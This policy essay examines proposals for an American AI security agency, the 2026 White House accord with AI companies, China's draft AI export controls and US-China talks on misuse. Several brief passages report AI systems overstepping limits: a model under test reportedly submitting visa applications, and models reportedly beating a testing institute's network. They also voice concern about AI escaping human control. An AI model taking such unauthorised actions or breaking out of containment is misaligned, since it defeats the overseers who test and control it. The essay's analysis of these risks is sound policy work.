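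ControlAI is mainly worried about AI that escapes human control, and its list of forbidden abilities is based on that worry. It would accept other locations for the agency, including the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or a committee like the one that reviews foreign investment. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies because the rules that limit government spying on Americans would make it hard for them to deal with American companies.

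Congress has moved towards establishing CAISI in law, but without giving it independence or licensing powers. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do this and leave the centre where it is, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House had not voted on the bill by mid-September.

Rasser published his case for an AI security review agency in July 2026, a month after the order against Anthropic. He wants a statute that creates the agency, emergency powers written for the purpose, protection against capture and enough money. One process would apply to every developer whose models raise comparable questions. He also wants allied countries to eventually recognise one another's reviews, so that developers don't have to repeat the same test in each country. Congress had not created his agency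 by early December. The three bills on frontier models would also base the power in statute, but they would give it to the Commerce Department.

The next Congress may be keener to regulate. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that its members have shown a strong desire for heavy regulation, but that their bills would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a chance for a lighter law.

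### Who does the work now

CAISI has the broadest role in testing and very little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, about a tenth of what the chemical weapons inspectorate spends. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right figure was. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire.

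The centre's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job and gave no reason (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which calls it "tiny". PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also gives the centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

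The NSA handles the most sensitive work on hacking. Under the executive order of 2 June, its director helps set a secret standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The government asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to "trusted partners", such as companies that run essential services. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch the director's mistakes and that the criteria for becoming a trusted partner are not public. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework's release so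 that Congress could use it in drafting a law.

In October Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its first action followed the submission of visa applications by a model that Anthropic was testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

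The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three areas: cybersecurity and essential infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Those areas cover most of what a nonproliferation agency would do, but a temporary group of busy officials can't run a laboratory or monitor the hosting sites.

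Britain put its testers in the science ministry. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that received £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It has no legal power over developers and depends on them for access to unreleased models. It publishes many of its results, including the December tests on Zero Energy, and can get classified advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. This arrangement is better for testing than the American one, but the institute could report that OpenAI's models had beaten its network and could not have stopped their release.

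### The accord of 29 September 2026

The task force also oversees a voluntary agreement. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and whether the model enters other computer systems without permission.
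2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding. At the same event, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

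A meeting on 3 December set the first dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that missing a date carries no penalty. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that no date applies to the auditors' actual work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any outsider had finished examining a model.

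The accord could still be useful, because a board committee that receives a bad audit will find it hard to claim later that it knew nothing. But the accord does little about proliferation, because none of its four layers deals with guarding weights or publishing them. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, has not signed it, and neither has any Chinese developer.

### Objections to any such agency

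The worry about capture is well founded, since most experts on frontier models work for the companies that make them. An agency would hire from those companies and lose staff back to them. ControlAI's plan for fees could make this worse. Its example is the Food and Drug Administration, which gets nearly half its budget from fees, but those fees come from a large industry. Because there are about five frontier laboratories, a single company might pay a fifth of the AI agency's costs and could threaten to stop submitting models. Congress could reduce this danger by setting the fee in law and paying the agency a fixed sum whether or not the fees came in.

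As another protection, the Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the government's assessments, while cleared officials keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict work for outsiders, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they rely on the Defense Department, so they would be a better check on developers than on the government.

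Politicisation is already a problem, even without an agency. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Rasser recounts that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". Michael is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees Anthropic's promises under the accord.

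Rasser argues convincingly that even a sound technical case needs a process people can trust, though he doesn't claim that the June order was retaliation. But a statute alone would not keep politics out. Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, before their terms ended, so the balanced commission in ControlAI's plan offers less protection than it once would have. Quick review by a judge and a duty to publish reasons would probably help more.

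Critics can also fairly ask why the country needs another body when Commerce, the NSA, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the FBI all do some of this work. If the new agency only added its own forms, developers would do more paperwork and attacks would be no harder to carry out. It would have to take over some of the existing tasks, starting with the tests. Some overlap is still worthwhile, because a second team that tests a model independently may find what the first one missed, and its results may prevent a bad decision like those that worried critics of the June order.

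Large companies could gain from the rules, because a licence would cost small companies as much as large ones. If approval costs $5 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to that of a $10 million one. A high threshold mostly solves this, since few small companies train anything near the frontier. The ban on purpose-built criminal systems needs no licence. The trusted-partner scheme deserves more suspicion, because a bank or power company on the list can use the strongest models to repair its systems before its competitors can. Without published criteria, a rejected company also has no basis for an appeal.

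Civil libertarians worry most about the state itself. An agency that knows which models can break into networks, and can withhold them from everyone else, has a capability that a government may want to use. Courts and legislators can guard against this only if they can see what they are supervising, and at present they can't see the framework.

The best protection is to divide the work. An independent agency would decide whether to block or suspend a model, and would have to defend its decision before a judge. The NSA and the nuclear laboratories would test models for it and share what they knew about attackers, but they could not issue orders. Commerce would keep control of export licences. This would be slower than a letter from a single minister, so the agency would need a temporary emergency power of the kind courts already grant. Until Congress creates such an agency, the easiest improvement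 would be to give CAISI more money, a permanent head and a duty to publish.

### A release in another country

An American agency could not order a Chinese company to keep its weights private, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. If Moonshot, a Chinese company, decided to publish a model that gives serious help with a pathogen, the agency could tell Hugging Face, an American company, not to host the file. But Moonshot could post it on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, and anyone in the United States could download it from there. A ban on possessing the file would deter American businesses, but not a terrorist who already plans to break more serious laws.

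Greg Allen raised the same objection to Gladstone's proposed ban on publishing model weights. If the United States outlawed open models above a certain size, he asked, "Would that just mean that the open source community would move to Europe?" It has since become clear that China can produce strong models even if no developers relocate there.

The United States can put indirect pressure on Chinese developers, mainly through chips. It could cut off the supply to a developer that published a dangerous model, or threaten to. This might work once or twice, but it would also give Chinese developers another reason to buy Chinese chips. And because the United States is trying to hold back China's whole AI industry, it will struggle to persuade China that a particular request is about terrorism. Britain and the European Union have even less influence over releases, since both American and Chinese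 developers are outside their territory.

#### China's draft controls

Only Beijing can give Moonshot a binding order, and draft rules that China's commerce ministry published on 16 October 2026 could become a basis for one. The rules would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

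A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, which is how one program sends requests to another. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

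The exemption means the rules would not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other model that people can already download. The simplified licence matters more for future releases. If a developer has to apply before publishing the weights of a listed model, the ministry gets a chance to refuse, or at least to ask what the model can do. But the ministry could also approve every application within a day, and the draft gives outsiders no way to prevent this.

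Neither American nor Chinese controls reach a criminal who has downloaded a Chinese model. The Chinese draft doesn't cover foreigners' use of hosted models. Lutnick's June order did, but American export law generally doesn't apply to published weights.

### The unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese

Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held regular talks on AI and national security. The participants are experts who don't speak for their governments. Several of them discussed misuse by criminals and terrorists in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays that opens with one by Chan.

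Kyle Chan argues that both countries want to protect their power grids, banks and citizens from such attackers, whatever else divides them. He proposes shared guidelines on what models should refuse to do, so that an attacker blocked by one country's models can't switch to the other's. The governments would also exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, and would set up emergency lines. A quick call could prevent mistaken retaliation if a terrorist group disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other.

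The Chinese contributors largely agree about the shared interest. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to begin with narrow problems, such as AI-assisted break-ins and biological misuse, and expand gradually. He objects to broad limits on the spread of AI because they could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks the two governments cannot solve the problem alone, because attackers will go wherever the rules are weakest, and calls for a wider nonproliferation framework.

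Michael O'Hanlon, an American participant, supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough while the great powers prepare to use the same technologies against each other. Official talks so far support his doubt. The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without a substantive result. Later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement Zheng calls largely symbolic.

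The shared interest is clearest for pathogens, because an engineered epidemic would cross borders. It is less clear for hacking, where the line between a private attacker and a state is often blurred. Files leaked in February 2024 from i-Soon, a private Chinese company, showed that it broke into foreign networks for Chinese government customers. Western governments also buy hacking services from private companies. Each side would hesitate to share a list of suspects that might include the other's contractors or its own.

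### Three routes to wider control

#### An agreement among suppliers

The countries whose companies make the strongest open-weight models, at present mainly China and the United States, could agree on what must happen before anyone publishes one. Each government would require a test for a few dangers, starting with help in making pathogens, and would tell the other when it refused a release, as members of the existing supplier groups do.

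Such an agreement fails if any one member breaks it. Suppose six developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all six hold back is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%. If national law raised each developer's chance of holding back to 99%, the chance that all six do so would rise to about 94%. Voluntary promises by companies are therefore a poor substitute for licensing.

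Checking compliance would be unusually easy. A country can hide a uranium plant for years, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, the other government can download and test the model the same day. By then it would be too late to recall the file, so the threat of losing chips, customers or licences would have to deter the release beforehand.

A suppliers' agreement would limit what both countries gave away but leave them free to build whatever they liked. Such an agreement has more encouraging precedents than a limit on what the great powers build. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They consider a nonproliferation regime with rules on use the only multilateral option with a strong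 precedent, though they warn that it may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons.

Both governments would still have to give something up. China gains customers and goodwill abroad from its open models. The United States would need a new law to cover publication. China's draft, which includes a simplified licence for open-source exports, may already be closer to what the agreement would need.

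#### A duty on every state

A suppliers' agreement would not stop a gang in a third country from converting an existing model. To address this, the Security Council could extend the approach of Resolution 1540 to AI. That resolution obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. Under a similar resolution for AI, each state would have to make it a crime to build or supply AI for listed harms, and would have to help other states' investigators. Sellers who are now beyond the reach of American courts would have fewer countries in which to avoid prosecution.

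This route suits purpose-built criminal systems and converted models, on which governments already agree to some extent. A state could also comply without deciding which frontier models are too dangerous to publish, which is the hardest question. Zheng suggests starting with the UN's existing scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance, which could clarify what each state must do to prevent misuse.

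Many governments could not carry out the duty on their own. As Qi points out, developing countries are often more exposed to AI-assisted crime and have fewer people to enforce the rules. Without money and training from richer states, they would pass a law and file a report but do little to enforce it. Other governments might enforce the duty too eagerly. Rights groups raised this concern about the UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, because it lets states demand one another's help with electronic evidence for a wide range of offences. A resolution on AI should therefore define the harms it covers narrowly, and it should not cover tools for organising protests.

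#### An international agency

An international body could inspect data centres, or go further and hold the most advanced AI itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the second idea an international monopoly and trace it to the early nuclear age. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than an inspection system, because inspectors would only have to check that nobody else was competing. But member states would give up a great deal of sovereignty.

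The IAEA's inspection methods apply largely to regional powers, and the great powers have never accepted anything as intrusive. They are even less likely to accept such inspections for AI that can hack, because a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows how it works, whereas missiles remain just as useful after an inspector has counted them. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was too soon to say whether nonproliferation, verification or a monopoly was the most feasible. Since then, the rivalry between the United States and China has not made the more ambitious options look any more achievable.

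An agency concerned with criminals and terrorists needs neither version and would gain more from common tests. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, formed a network of AI institutes in November 2024, and Rasser's mutual recognition could grow out of it. China is not a member, but American and Chinese testers could still begin with a published model, since both sides can already download it. They could run the same harmless stand-in for a pathogen task and compare scores without revealing secrets.
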